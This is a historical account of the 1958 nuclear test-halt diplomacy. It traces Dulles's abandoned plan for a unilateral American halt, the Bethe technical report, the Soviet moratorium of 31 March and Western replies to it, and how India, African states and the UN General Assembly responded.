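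Dulles tried to arrange an American announcement over a single weekend. He saw Strauss on Saturday, 22 March, and arranged to see him again on Sunday with Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence. On Sunday he also telephoned Eisenhower, who was in Augusta, Georgia. According to the State Department's *Record of Telephone Conversation Between Eisenhower and John Foster Dulles*, he wanted the president to announce the next day that the summer test series would be the last of his administration. Dulles argued that if they waited, the Soviets would move first and "we would be aping them". He thought the gesture would be dramatic and "would not cost much", because it would bind the country for only a couple of years. He planned to give the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, a few hours' notice by telephone.

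### The meeting of 24 March

Eisenhower met Dulles and Dulles's opponents at the White House on Monday afternoon. Besides Strauss and Quarles, the opponents included General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Neil McElroy, the secretary of defence. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence and the secretary's brother, also attended. The list of those present does not include Lodge or James Killian, the president's science adviser, whose experts were finishing the study Eisenhower had ordered in January.

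Dulles gives the fullest account in *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*. He told the group that intelligence analysts thought Khrushchev might announce a voluntary suspension of nuclear tests within two or three days, which would put the United States in an awkward position. He argued that being well regarded abroad was vital in the long run because the country had to do more than win a military war.

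He had brought a draft statement for Eisenhower. It confirmed the summer tests and said that the president did not intend to authorise any more for two years after them, because the country would then have a very strong deterrent and "no early need" for further tests. Laboratory research would go on. If the United States had to resume testing, it could do much of it underground, where no radiation would enter the atmosphere. The draft maintained that fallout from tests was not dangerous, and justified stopping by the strength of the American arsenal instead.

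Washington had considered three versions of a halt in eleven weeks, and the last was much the simplest:

| Proposal | Length and start | Inspection | Cut-off | Soviet agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stassen, January | Two years from 1 September 1958 | Eight to twelve stations in each country | Left to later talks | Necessary |
| Farley, March | Three years from 1 January 1959 | Control posts, agreed beforehand | Tests resume if there is no agreement in three years | Necessary |
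| Dulles, 24 March | Two years after the summer series | None | None | Not necessary |

Dulles had removed everything that required negotiation so that Eisenhower could speak at once. This meant giving up the link to the cut-off and, with it, inspection, which Farley had listed among the main benefits of a negotiated halt.

Strauss, Quarles and Twining strongly opposed the draft, and McElroy opposed it to some extent. Eisenhower asked whether he could present the decision as a routine administrative matter, but the group saw difficulties with that too. Strauss offered his own statement, which Dulles thought would win little favour because it repeated the familiar demand for a cut-off. Dulles also pointed out that the United States could decide alone not to hold another test series, but that changing the agreed disarmament proposals would require consulting the allies and so could not be done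 before the Soviet announcement.

Dulles dropped his proposal. He was most impressed by Twining's argument that the allies might think the Americans had become frightened. He also worried that Macmillan and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, might be embarrassed if Washington suddenly seemed to adopt the view of their political enemies. Dulles had told the Council in January that a concession would look like fear. He had since come to think that a Soviet halt would do more damage, but he had allowed two days to persuade people who had held the opposite view for years.

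Dulles's note is only a few paragraphs long, so it may well leave out military arguments that Strauss, Quarles and Twining made. Quarles certainly had some ready, because three days earlier he had sent the scientists a long list of weapons projects that a halt would damage.

### Observers instead of a halt

On 25 March Strauss telephoned the White House to say that Dulles had come to agree with him. *Memorandum for the Record by Goodpaster* records the call and Strauss's complaint of a "vacuum", since the meeting had adopted neither man's paper. The claim about Dulles is Strauss's account of a private conversation, and he had an interest in the result.

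Dulles sounded less convinced when he spoke to Lodge the same day. The State Department's *Record of Telephone Conversation Between Lodge and John Foster Dulles* shows Lodge predicting that the Americans were "likely to get scooped" and suggesting that they promise to stop after the next tests. Dulles replied that he had worked on a suspension all weekend with the Pentagon and the commission, but that they had finally decided against it. He then complained at some length that decisions that were right individually made the country look militaristic over time, so he seems to have accepted defeat without changing his mind about the problem.

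The president still had a demonstration of a clean bomb to announce. Officials drafted an invitation to United Nations scientists to watch a large, low-fallout explosion in the Pacific that summer. In *Memorandum From Washburn (USIA) to Cutler*, Washburn wrote that the United States Information Agency, which handled American publicity abroad, thought it would be better not to hold the demonstration unless the device was at least 90 per cent free of fallout. Even a six-megaton explosion that was 95 per cent clean would release as much fission debris as 15 Hiroshima bombs.

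Eisenhower read out the invitation on 26 March. He said the fallout would be "drastically reduced" but gave no percentage (Eisenhower, 1958, *The President's News Conference*). Lodge had asked Dulles why the government was announcing this so far ahead of an event due in August.

A reporter then asked whether the administration had any information that Khrushchev might stop testing unilaterally. The president answered, "I don't know anything about the possibility of their making a statement." This was untrue, since Dulles had warned him by telephone on Sunday and in person on Monday. By denying it, Eisenhower also missed a modest opportunity to point out, before the announcement drew the world's attention, that the Soviet Union was about to stop just after finishing a large series of tests.

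Dulles himself disclosed the White House meeting on 1 April, the day after the Soviet announcement. He explained that the United States could not adopt such a plan merely for propaganda, according to *Nuclear Test Ban* (1958), a report from Washington in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*. Dulles's private record of the meeting does not mention that objection. Senator Hubert Humphrey, who chaired the Senate's disarmament subcommittee, replied that it was Dulles who had advised Eisenhower to reject a unilateral halt. Humphrey was at most half right, since Dulles had proposed the halt before he abandoned it.

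### What the Bethe report concluded

The technical study reached Killian on 27 March, three days too late for the White House meeting. Hans Bethe chaired the working group, whose members came from the weapons laboratories, the armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA. The summary and conclusions appear in the State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*. Many of the figures missing from that version are in an appendix to a later *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (1958).

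Bethe's group found that the existing American instruments, all outside Soviet territory, could detect and identify almost any explosion of ten kilotons or more in the air or near the ground. At three kilotons, the chance of doing so fell to about 30 per cent. With about 70 stations inside the Soviet Union and China, and flights to sample the air, the system could identify such explosions down to one kiloton.

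Underground explosions were harder to identify. The 70 stations would register a one-kiloton blast, but they would also register about 2,500 natural disturbances at least that strong each year. Analysts could positively identify 88 per cent as earthquakes, which left about 300 to investigate on the ground. If they ignored everything below five kilotons, the number to investigate fell to about 35.

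Proof of an underground test would be difficult to find even at the right place. Bethe and the physicist Harold Brown described Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American underground test in 1957. Most observers two and a half miles away felt nothing, and nearly all the solid radioactive debris lay in a thin shell 55 feet from the explosion. Seismographs could locate a disturbance only to within about five miles, so inspectors would have to find the tunnel and then drill in exactly the right direction. Testing in loose ground might also make a ten-kiloton explosion look like a one-kiloton explosion.

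The group countered that an inspection system did not need to catch every test, only to make cheating too risky, and that the risk would rise quickly for a country that needed several explosions. If inspectors had a 30 per cent chance of catching each test, independent of the others, a series of five would escape detection only about one time in six. The CIA member thought that far fewer than 70 stations would deter a serious programme of secret tests. American intelligence had also estimated in December that if the Soviets badly needed to test and the risk of detection was fairly high, they would probably denounce a moratorium openly and blame the West.

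Bethe's group expected the United States to be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly every weight of warhead at the end of 1958. If both countries kept testing indefinitely, both would approach the same physical limits, and the Soviets would improve faster because they had further to go. Taken alone, this is an argument for the United States to stop testing while it was ahead.

But the lead mattered less than it appeared to. Soviet rockets could lift heavier warheads, so Soviet designers had less need to make theirs small. American planners wanted a missile with a range of 1,500 miles, while the Soviets apparently needed only about 1,000. They also wanted a submarine missile with twice the Soviet range, and small nuclear weapons to offset the larger armies of the Soviet bloc. The Soviets would probably have warheads for most of their major needs by the end of the year, and could expect to learn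 more through espionage during a halt. American laboratories would deteriorate quickly if their staff believed that testing had stopped for good.

Quarles (1958) argued this side of the case in *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense*. He expected the gap to narrow with or without tests, though more slowly without them. A September halt would cut short research on explosions at very high altitude, which the United States needed for defence against missiles, and on a cheaper second generation of missile warheads. He agreed with the Joint Chiefs that a halt would in the long run be to the "distinct disadvantage" of the United States, and would accept one only as part of a wider agreement. The panel told him that some of his points fell outside its technical task and did not consider his paper. Quarles then had it sent to the Council separately, in another *Memorandum From Lay to the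 NSC* (1958).

Later accounts differ on whether Bethe's group recommended a suspension. Its report did not recommend one, although the State Department's summary volume describes the group as "supporting a suspension". The members could not agree whether stopping would be a net military advantage or disadvantage, and Killian wrote in his covering letter that they had excluded the policy question. Their only firm opinion on timing was that a halt before the end of Hardtack was undesirable and practically not feasible. The summary's description may come from mistaking their finding that a halt could largely be monitored for a judgement that it was wise. The summary also dates the Soviet announcement to 27 March, four days early.

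### What acting first would have gained

If Eisenhower had read out the draft on 24 March, the United States would have been the first to promise a halt but not the first to stop testing. It was about to begin a test series that would last into the summer, while the Soviet Union had just finished one and could have responded within days by stopping immediately. The United States would then have been testing in the Pacific for months while the Soviet Union was not, much as happened anyway.

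On 8 April, Eisenhower complained to Khrushchev that the Soviet Union had stopped testing only after an intense series, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Khrushchev would surely have made the same complaint about the American statement promising to stop after Hardtack.

Announcing a halt first would still have brought some benefit. Newspapers would have reported the Soviet announcement as a response to an American one, and governments friendly to Washington could have cited an end date when defending the summer tests. The military drawbacks were also fairly small by Strauss's own account in January, when he expected a two-year stop to cause the laboratories no serious setback. The large Pacific series of 1954, 1956 and 1958 were two years apart anyway, although the United States would have had to give up the smaller tests it usually held in Nevada in between.

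The loss in bargaining power is harder to estimate. An unconditional promise of two years without tests would have removed one reason for Moscow to accept inspectors. But Farley had already warned that a Soviet halt would weaken Washington's position, so the Americans were likely to lose some leverage whichever side announced a halt first. The more immediate danger was to relations with Britain, because Macmillan's government had not finished developing its own weapons and still had no right to American designs. Telephoning London a few hours in advance would not have solved that problem.

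An American announcement would probably not have reassured Soviet leaders about American intentions. They could see the preparations for tests in the Pacific as easily as Washington could see theirs, and Dulles had designed the promise so that the United States would give up little. Its value lay almost entirely in its effect on third parties, which would have been greatest if Eisenhower had made the promise in January, when Stassen and Lodge raised the issue and the Soviet test series still had weeks to run.

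## The announcement of 31 March 1958 and the charge of propaganda

The Supreme Soviet met in joint session on 31 March, a week after Dulles had failed to win over the others at the White House meeting. The deputies passed a law on selling state tractors to collective farms and approved Khrushchev's new government. Gromyko then proposed that the Soviet Union unilaterally stop nuclear testing. Zaria Vostoka (1958), the Communist Party newspaper in Soviet Georgia, published the proceedings the next morning.

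### The speech and the decree

Gromyko argued that whenever one side held a test series, the other hurried to catch up. He said stopping would be easier while only three countries had the bomb, and warned that some people in France wanted their country to be next.

Gromyko acknowledged that nobody had established exactly how much harm fallout from the tests did. But he argued that even if the chance of its harming living people and their descendants was only 50 per cent, or 25, or even 10, no government could ignore such a risk to millions of people. American officials could not answer this merely by pointing to doubts in the evidence, since he had already conceded them.

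Kurchatov spoke after him and was bolder. According to *USSR Ends H-Tests* (1958), a report in the Vancouver Communist weekly Pacific Tribune, he said that testing at the current rate would cause inherited diseases in several million people per generation. He also said that the Soviet forces now had every kind of atomic and hydrogen weapon. Dulles had planned to justify an American halt in much the same way, by pointing to the strength of the existing arsenal.

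The deputies approved the decree unanimously. It ended Soviet tests of all atomic and hydrogen weapons and instructed the government to urge the other nuclear powers to stop too, everywhere and for all time. If those powers went on testing, the Soviet government would "of course be free to act" as the country's security required. The decree did not provide for inspections, say how long the halt would last or set a deadline for the other powers to answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cessation of Nuclear Tests* (1958), a newsletter for scientists interested in public policy, pointed out that the decree also gave no starting date.

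The deputies also wrote directly to the US Congress, the British Parliament and the legislatures of all other countries. According to Press's *Appeal by Russia* (1958), they told the British that they deeply regretted that the West had not accepted a joint halt from 1 January. These letters gave opposition politicians a text to raise with their own governments.

A separate appeal went to the West German parliament, which had voted on 25 March to let the government equip its army with nuclear weapons. Gromyko devoted the long final part of his speech to that vote and warned that it would create a new obstacle to any disarmament agreement. He publicly linked the German question to the test halt, but this is weak evidence that the question had influenced Khrushchev's decision in February.

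Khrushchev wrote to Eisenhower and Macmillan on 4 April. The N.Z. Press Association's *End of Nuclear Tests* (1958) quotes the letter to Eisenhower, in which Khrushchev dated the halt from 31 March and repeated the condition about further Western tests. He also suggested that the Soviet Union and the United States, which had developed nuclear weapons first and held large stocks, act together "as initiators in the noble cause" of ending tests.

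### The replies from Washington and London

The American government had a statement ready and issued it, with Eisenhower's approval, within an hour of the announcement, according to *World Reactions To Soviet A-Bomb Move* (1958), another report in Press. It called the halt a propaganda manoeuvre to create the image of a "peaceloving Soviet Government" and warned that Moscow could secretly break its promise at any time. Officials conceded that the step was shrewdly timed. The next day Dulles said that the Pacific tests would go ahead.

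Eisenhower replied to Khrushchev on 8 April, after Macmillan had made minor changes to the draft. According to the State Department, Eisenhower's press secretary, James Hagerty, had suggested a high-level United Nations conference to agree to end both the testing and the production of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower thought the idea might "make Khrushchev squirm", but the letter did not include it.

In the letter, Eisenhower called it peculiar that the Soviet Union should promise "in bold headlines" not to test again and add "in small type" that it might. He wrote that the real problem was the weapons themselves, and he asked Khrushchev to accept a cut-off. He also complained that the Soviets had tested in secret, while the United States announced its series in advance. In March 1957, the United States and Britain had offered to register their tests with the United Nations and admit some foreign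 observers if the Soviet Union would do the same, but Moscow had never answered.

Eisenhower also offered to have technicians from both sides start studying at once what controls were necessary, before their governments had agreed on any disarmament measure. He and Dulles discussed by telephone that morning whether this meant studying inspection for a test halt without also studying the cut-off. Eisenhower thought the question "not an easy one", but they agreed that supervision in any field would be a step forward. Although he dismissed the Soviet halt, his offer slightly loosened the link between tests and the cut-off that had helped cause the London talks to fail.

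According to Hansard (1958), the official record of British parliamentary debates, Macmillan told the House of Commons on 1 April that the Russians had announced their halt after finishing an "extensive and accelerated" series, just before the American tests and with a British series still incomplete. Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the Labour opposition, replied that the Soviet tests would never have taken place if the West had accepted Moscow's 1957 offer of a supervised suspension. He feared that some country would always say it needed a few more tests before stopping.

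A few minutes later, Viscount Hinchingbrooke, a Conservative member, wanted Britain to complete its current test series, after which it would be "on all fours with the Russians" and could consider proposing a suspension.

### Newspapers that blamed Washington too

British newspapers split over whether to take the halt seriously. The Daily Sketch called it "K's Big April First Trick", while others wanted Britain to make a similar gesture. The Times complained that the Russians had been winning "far too many easy successes while the West appeared confused".

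In Paris, Le Figaro objected that the announcement was a declaration of intentions without means of control, but Paris-Journal thought it exposed a Western policy that seemed to have no clear aim. The West German chancellor, Adenauer, was more open to the offer than Washington or Le Figaro. He said that if it was serious, it might make a general, controlled abolition of atomic weapons possible.

Several American newspapers agreed with the government that the halt was propaganda but criticised the government for losing the contest for world opinion. *Press Views On A-Test Ban* (1958), also in Press, quotes the Cleveland Plain Dealer: "Of course it is propaganda, but of the most effective sort." The Providence Journal wrote that American timidity over suspending tests had made the damage worse, and that Washington had publicly predicted the announcement but could then only repeat "stale complaints"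 about Soviet insincerity. Time scornfully called such critics the "strength-through-propaganda set" and quoted the Washington Post's view that the halt had put the United States in "an extremely ugly position before world opinion".

Eleanor Roosevelt, the former first lady, sided with the critics in her newspaper column, *My Day*. She called the halt a diplomatic triumph and could not understand why Washington had not brought the negotiations to some conclusion sooner (Roosevelt, 1958). She had found no enthusiasm for the American promise of a clean bomb, which Gromyko had mocked in his speech, and wrote that people "want no bombs".

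These extracts are a small selection, mostly chosen by news agencies, so they cannot tell us how opinion divided overall. But they show that calling the halt propaganda was a poor defence, because a reader could accept the charge and still think the United States should have stopped testing first.

The charge of propaganda also included factual complaints that Moscow had stopped testing just after a series, kept the right to resume, offered no verification and chosen a moment that would embarrass the United States before its Pacific tests.

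### A series just finished

The complaint about the series was correct. Test records made public after the Cold War list thirteen Soviet explosions between 4 January and 22 March 1958, with a combined yield of about 3.4 megatons, and two other shots that released almost no energy. Eleven of the thirteen came in the four weeks from 23 February.

The Soviet Union had held only sixteen tests in all of 1957, including six in 40 days that spring and eight in 50 days that autumn. Eisenhower was therefore justified in writing of "unprecedented intensity" if he meant the pace of the explosions, but the autumn 1957 series had been more powerful than the one he was describing, at about 5.1 megatons.

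Gaitskell and the Supreme Soviet had a partly fair answer. Moscow had offered to stop on 1 January, and a joint halt then would have prevented all thirteen tests. But Bulganin had made the offer only three weeks before that date, to governments that had just refused to separate a test halt from other measures. The Soviet laboratories were also ready to test on 4 January.

The more general Soviet reply was that somebody had to begin. The deputies wrote in the decree that they wanted to make a practical start towards ending tests everywhere, and the Soviet government repeated this in a later statement to the United Nations. Even a government that sincerely wanted a ban would have preferred to finish its own series first, so the order of events is weak evidence about sincerity, and how much testing the Soviet Union gave up afterwards matters more.

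### What the promise cost

The previous year's tests give a rough idea of when the next Soviet series would have been due. In 1957 the Soviet Union went 128 days without a test between its spring and autumn series. The next large series began in February, 136 days after the autumn series ended, with only three small tests in between. A similar gap after 22 March 1958 would have put the next series at the end of July or the start of August. If the Soviet Union had kept to the previous year's dates, the series would have begun on 22 August.

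Because Soviet tests came in series, a monthly average would overestimate how many tests the Soviet Union gave up by halting. It held 27 tests in the twelve months to 31 March 1958, or slightly more than two a month. The table compares a projection from that average with an estimate that assumes the same pattern of series as in the previous year. The table leaves out the two shots with almost no yield.

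| Length of the halt | Tests given up at the average rate | Tests given up if the series pattern repeated |
|---|---|---|
| One month, to 30 April 1958 | 2 | 0 |
| Six months, to 30 September 1958 | 13 or 14 | 6 to 8 |
| Twelve months, to 31 March 1959 | 27 | 22 |

The six-month figure depends on when the series would have begun. If it had begun on 22 August, six of the eight autumn tests would have fallen before the end of September. With an earlier start, all eight would have. A full year's halt would have prevented the laboratories from holding an autumn series, a spring series and a few tests in between.

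These estimates come from a single year, and the weapons programme was growing. The Soviet Union held 21 tests in the five weeks after it resumed testing on 30 September 1958, so the twelve-month figure may well be too low, although some of those devices had probably accumulated during the halt.

On the day Eisenhower wrote to Khrushchev, the Soviet Union had gone 17 days without a test. It had gone more than seven times as long the previous summer without promising anything. The halt began to hold back Soviet testing only in late July or August, and it had delayed the next series by roughly five to nine weeks when tests resumed on 30 September. Keeping the promise for a year would have given foreign governments much better evidence that the Soviet Union wanted tests to end.

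### The freedom to resume

The *Statement by the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission* (1957) had announced in September that the next American test series in the Pacific would begin the following April. The Soviet deputies therefore voted for a halt knowing that American tests would probably release them from it within about a month. The Soviet Union was unlikely to test in that month, so the firm part of the promise barely constrained it. After that, Moscow could decide how long the halt lasted.

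Eisenhower's remark about small type was therefore fair, although few governments would have stopped testing without such a condition. Gromyko told the deputies that anyone who expected the Soviet Union to disarm while the West armed was mistaken. Dulles's draft had also allowed that the United States might have to resume.

Because of this condition, the halt did little to reassure Washington about Soviet intentions. But it increased pressure on the West from third parties, because Moscow had named in advance who would be to blame if tests resumed. Within days, Roosevelt wrote that the Soviets had made the length of their halt depend on the other nuclear powers, so the United States and Britain "must bear the entire responsibility for continuing these tests". In the Commons, Aneurin Bevan, Labour's spokesman on foreign affairs, asked Macmillan how he would answer if the Russians resumed testing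 and said that the West had turned down their offer.

### Checking the halt from abroad

Moscow offered no inspection of its own halt, but it did not reject international control of a general halt. In his letter to Zhou, Khrushchev recalled that the earlier Soviet proposal for a halt of two or three years had included international supervision. He also mentioned "the necessary international control" to Eisenhower, who asked what "necessary" meant.

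Gromyko claimed that modern instruments could easily detect any nuclear explosion, and a recent American mistake helped his case. On 6 March the Atomic Energy Commission reported that instruments no more than about 250 miles away had recorded Rainier, the underground test of September 1957. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the journalist I. F. Stone found newspaper reports of recordings in Toronto and Rome, got a list of seismic stations from a government agency, and asked the commission to explain. On 10 March the commission issued a correction, saying that a station in Alaska had recorded the explosion from 2,320 miles away.

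Willard Libby, a commissioner, called the error inadvertent. But the chairman of the congressional atomic energy committee recalled that commission officials had told committee members about the Alaskan recording in January. Three weeks after the correction, Gromyko accused the commission of concealing scientific data that proved control was entirely possible.

Gromyko was right that the commission had published a misleading figure, but the correct figure did not prove what he claimed. Libby pointed out that a distant station might record a tremor without being able to identify it as a nuclear explosion, and Bethe's group had just reached a similar conclusion about small underground tests. Bevan made a milder version of the same mistake when he told the Commons that Eisenhower believed any important explosion was detectable. The Federation's newsletter quotes Eisenhower as adding the condition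 "with proper inspection facilities".

Tests in the air were easier to detect. All thirteen Soviet explosions of early 1958 were in the air, and nine had yields above ten kilotons, which Bethe's group thought existing American instruments could almost always identify. American intelligence eventually gave serial numbers to all but one, a test of 0.16 kilotons, though it may have identified some of the smaller ones from later evidence. Even so, Washington could be confident in April 1958 that it would notice another similar series.

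The Soviet Union could still have tested secretly underground, but it had little reason to take that risk when it would soon be free to resume testing openly. The lack of inspection also did the United States little harm while it continued its own tests. It became a serious objection only if the Americans intended to stop too, because they would then be giving up tests in return for a promise they could not fully check.

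### The timing of the American series

The complaint about embarrassment is the hardest to test, because it concerns intention. Time reported that on the day after Khrushchev became premier, his government protested against the American tests planned for April to August. Three days later, Gromyko announced the halt. Soviet leaders clearly wanted people to compare the two countries' behaviour that summer.

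The date may still have been the obvious choice for reasons other than propaganda. The Soviet test series ended on 22 March, the American series began about five weeks later, and the new Supreme Soviet held its first session in between. If the Soviet government had waited for the Americans to finish in August, its own next series would have been due or already under way. Almost any date that suited the Soviet laboratories would therefore have embarrassed the United States.

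The embarrassment also depended on American choices. The United States had published its test timetable six months earlier, expected the Soviet announcement for at least a week, and decided to go ahead with the tests without promising to stop afterwards.

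## The contest for opinion in nonaligned countries, 1958

American newspapers that criticised Washington's handling of the Soviet halt were often concerned about opinion in nonaligned countries. The Cleveland Plain Dealer, quoted in *Press Views On A-Test Ban*, wrote of a struggle for "the uncommitted parts of the world", meaning countries such as India, Egypt, Indonesia and Ghana, which belonged to neither Cold War alliance. They had no nuclear weapons, but they voted in the UN General Assembly, and Stassen had warned in January that Asia and Africa would probably tip the balance there.

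Dulles conceded that Moscow had scored "a certain propaganda victory, or at least, a success". Time, which reported the remark, warned that people who constantly talk about propaganda risk thinking that everyone else is more gullible than they are. The warning was apt because several nonaligned governments had wanted an end to testing since 1954 or soon after, for reasons of their own.

### How Moscow reached foreign audiences

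Soviet leaders wrote to governments, as Bulganin had in December 1957, and to parliaments, as the Supreme Soviet did when it announced the halt. They also had sympathetic international organisations, including the Soviet-backed World Peace Council, which campaigned against nuclear weapons in many countries. The Afro-Asian People's Solidarity Conference met in Cairo from 26 December 1957 to 1 January 1958. Its delegates, including a Soviet group, represented political movements rather than governments.

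*Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958), by the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, the American agency that monitored foreign radio and newspapers, shows how one Soviet argument spread. In November 1957 Khrushchev complained that American bombers were constantly in the air with hydrogen bombs and that an accident could start a war. Bulganin repeated the complaint in his letters. The Cairo delegates then resolved that such flights "may result in the outbreak of atomic war even by mischance", and the World Peace Council's bureau made a similar statement on 25 March. Moscow may not have written either statement, since people in Cairo could fear an accidental war without Soviet prompting. But Soviet leaders benefited when people who did not speak for their government repeated their argument.

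Bulganin adjusted the argument to his readers. He warned the French, Italian and Norwegian leaders that somebody might deliberately use such a flight to start a war, but he left this warning out when he wrote to Macmillan and Nehru.

From late November to mid-April, Moscow radio broadcast 119 commentaries on the bombers. On 18 April Gromyko publicly protested against the flights, and Moscow broadcast 249 more in about two weeks. Soviet listeners heard only 3 of the first 119 and 15 of the next 249, so the campaign was aimed almost entirely at foreigners. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service thought it had begun as an attempt to exploit neutralist feeling and fear of war in countries allied with the United States, which would make nonaligned countries only part of the audience.

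These figures show that within three weeks of the announcement of the test halt, Soviet broadcasters were putting great effort into a different complaint about American nuclear weapons. They do not show how much time Moscow radio gave to the halt itself.

### The Arctic inspection proposal

Gromyko asked the UN Security Council to stop American bombers from flying over the Arctic towards the Soviet Union. The United States answered by proposing international inspection of the Arctic, which would reassure each side that the other was not preparing a surprise attack. The Council debated the proposal in the week ending 4 May, and the Soviet Union vetoed it.

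A month after Washington dismissed the test halt, Moscow refused an American offer that sounded reasonable to outsiders. Soviet broadcast commentaries about the bombers fell to 27 over the next two weeks. The subject may have grown stale, but Soviet commentators also had less to gain from complaining about the flights once the Americans could reply that Moscow had vetoed a way to make them safer.

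The Arctic inspection proposal was less suited to winning over Asia and Africa. It dealt with the danger of a surprise attack between the two great powers, while Nehru and others had asked for an end to nuclear tests. Governments could welcome inspection and still want the Pacific tests to stop.

### The clean bomb abroad

The United States tried to answer the complaint about fallout by promising cleaner weapons and inviting foreigners to see one tested. American officials had considered using observers in August 1954, when the Operations Coordinating Board, a committee of senior officials who coordinated foreign policy among departments, listed ways to reduce foreign hostility to tests. Its *Check List of Actions to Reduce World Antagonisms* (1954) suggested steps that would not have reduced the number of tests: letting friendly governments observe tests or take part in them, releasing data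 on the effects of Soviet explosions, and encouraging foreigners to speak and write about the protection that American weapons gave them.

The 1958 demonstration had the same limitation, and the figures were awkward. Eisenhower had already publicly described such a weapon as 96 per cent clean. Washburn calculated that a device that only just met the US Information Agency's minimum standard would leave as much fallout contamination as 30 Hiroshima bombs.

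Moscow refused to send observers. According to the news report *Boycott by Russia*, the Soviet note called the invitation "a pretext to justify further atomic and hydrogen weapons tests" and cited the UN scientific committee that was studying the effects of radiation. Czechoslovakia also refused. By 17 July six countries had accepted, none of them in Asia or Africa: Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, France and Sweden. Japan, Mexico and Argentina had not replied.

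By then the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to cancel the demonstration. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Resume of OCB Luncheon Resume, 16 July 1958* (1958) records the board's two main objections to cancelling. The president had repeated the offer in public several times, and foreigners might conclude that the United States was making less progress towards clean weapons than it had expected. Both objections concerned the embarrassment of withdrawing the invitation rather than the demonstration's chances of winning anyone over. In the end the United States did not hold the demonstration.

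### India's case against both powers

Nehru had called for a standstill in April 1954, about a year before the Soviet Union first proposed a test ban. Clemens and Griffiths note that by December 1955 the UN General Assembly had included India's suggestion of a test ban among the proposals that the five-power disarmament subcommittee should study.

V. K. Krishna Menon, India's leading spokesman on disarmament, gave seven reasons for stopping tests, according to records of the Parliament of India (1956). He argued that smaller countries might one day make their own bombs and that stopping would be a first step towards nuclear disarmament. He also appealed to world opinion, citing protests by Japan, Indonesia, Burma and India and the views of the Bandung Conference, a meeting of Asian and African governments in 1955. Together, he said, these represented more than half of the world's population.

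On 28 November 1957 Nehru publicly appealed to the leaders of "America and Russia" to stop all test explosions. A note to Eisenhower's cabled reply quotes the appeal. Twelve days after Nehru's appeal, Bulganin sent a letter proposing a joint halt from 1 January 1958. He may have planned the letter before Nehru spoke, but in it Moscow offered much of what the most prominent nonaligned leader had just asked for.

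India kept pushing for an end to nuclear tests through the winter before Moscow announced its halt in March 1958. The N.Z. Press Association's *Nehru And Siroky Call For End* reports that on 5 January Nehru and the Czechoslovak prime minister, Viliam Siroky, jointly called for an immediate end to tests as a first step towards disarmament. On 10 February the Indian president told Parliament that his government would continue to press for a suspension at the United Nations and elsewhere (Parliament of India, 1958).

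India had reason to direct its appeals for an end to nuclear tests to both the United States and the Soviet Union. The Wire's *Homi Bhabha, Jawaharlal Nehru and the Bomb* argues that doing so made India look genuinely nonaligned and gave it a larger role in diplomacy than its material power warranted. India also insisted that disarmament bodies include countries without nuclear weapons. Moscow's halt could help bring about an end to tests, but India would have weakened its own position by treating the Soviet Union as simply in the right.

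### What the African states asked for at Accra

Eight governments sent representatives to the first Conference of Independent African States, held in Accra, Ghana, from 15 to 22 April 1958. *Conferences of Independent African States* lists them as Ethiopia, Ghana, Liberia, Libya, Morocco, the Sudan, Tunisia and the United Arab Republic, which Egypt and Syria had formed that February. They met after the Soviet halt and just before the American series began, so it would have been easy to praise the Soviet Union and condemn the United States.

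The disarmament resolution in the Conference of Independent African States' *Declaration and Resolutions* (1958) called on the great powers as a group to stop producing nuclear weapons and suspend all tests, both for the sake of world peace and as a symbol of their professed devotion to human rights. It did not mention that the Soviet Union had stopped testing three weeks earlier.

The delegates condemned nuclear tests anywhere in the world, but they singled out plans for tests in the Sahara. France, which was fighting a war in Algeria, planned to test in the Algerian desert and exploded its first bomb there in 1960. For these governments, the most immediate threat came from France, which was not yet a nuclear power and which neither Moscow nor Washington controlled.

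They also complained that no African country belonged to the international bodies dealing with disarmament, and they asked the United Nations to correct this. A halt negotiated by three governments would have met their demand about tests without giving them any say in the talks.

The governments at the Conference of Independent African States went further than the Soviet halt by asking for an end to nuclear weapons production as well as tests. But unlike Washington, they did not make a test suspension conditional on a cut-off in production.

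### The votes of November 1958

By the time the General Assembly took up the question that autumn, Moscow and Washington had almost reversed their positions on testing. The Soviet Union had resumed tests on 30 September. The United States and Britain had offered to suspend theirs for one year from 31 October, the day the three nuclear powers began talks in Geneva on ending tests.

India and Yugoslavia worked hard to find a text that everyone could support in the First Committee, which prepares disarmament resolutions for the UN General Assembly. They failed mainly because of a disagreement over whether the nuclear powers would still be bound to stop testing if the Geneva talks broke down. According to the committee record, a South African delegate said that the three powers were divided over control.

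India's draft, co-sponsored by thirteen other countries, called for tests to stop until the nuclear powers agreed on controls. Early on 1 November the committee deleted the paragraph containing that call by 36 votes to 26, with 19 abstentions, and India withdrew the rest. Three days later the sponsors brought a new version to the full Assembly. The UN General Assembly's *The Discontinuance of Atomic and Hydrogen Weapons Tests* (1958) warned in its preamble that continued testing would encourage more countries to make and test nuclear weapons.

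Arthur Lall of India told the Assembly that the draft treated controls as necessary and urgent. According to the UN General Assembly's *779th Plenary Meeting* (1958), he said the draft's sponsors believed that "the Geneva talks must succeed", and that it was better to urge success than to provide for failure. If the talks stalled, a new disarmament commission could take up the matter.

The British delegate, Allan Noble, objected that the draft would in effect end testing permanently, even without agreement on controls. Lodge said it would provide "the shadow, and not the substance". Both had a point, since a country that had already obtained a halt would have less reason to accept inspectors. But India could reply that insisting on controls first had produced no agreement in more than four years.

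Delegates on both sides accused their opponents of putting the cart before the horse. The Philippine delegate said this of India for asking countries to stop testing before they agreed on controls, and the Czechoslovak delegate said it of the Americans for discussing controls before disarmament.

The Assembly voted on the following texts about tests and disarmament talks:

| Main sponsors | What the text asked for | For | Against | Abstained |
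|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and 16 others | Early agreement on a controlled suspension, and no tests during the talks | 49 | 9 | 22 |
| India and 13 others | An immediate halt until the nuclear powers agreed on controls | 27 | 41 | 13 |
| Austria, Japan and Sweden | Success at Geneva and a report on any agreement | 55 | 9 | 12 |
| India and Yugoslavia | A disarmament commission open to every UN member | 75 | 0 | 3 |

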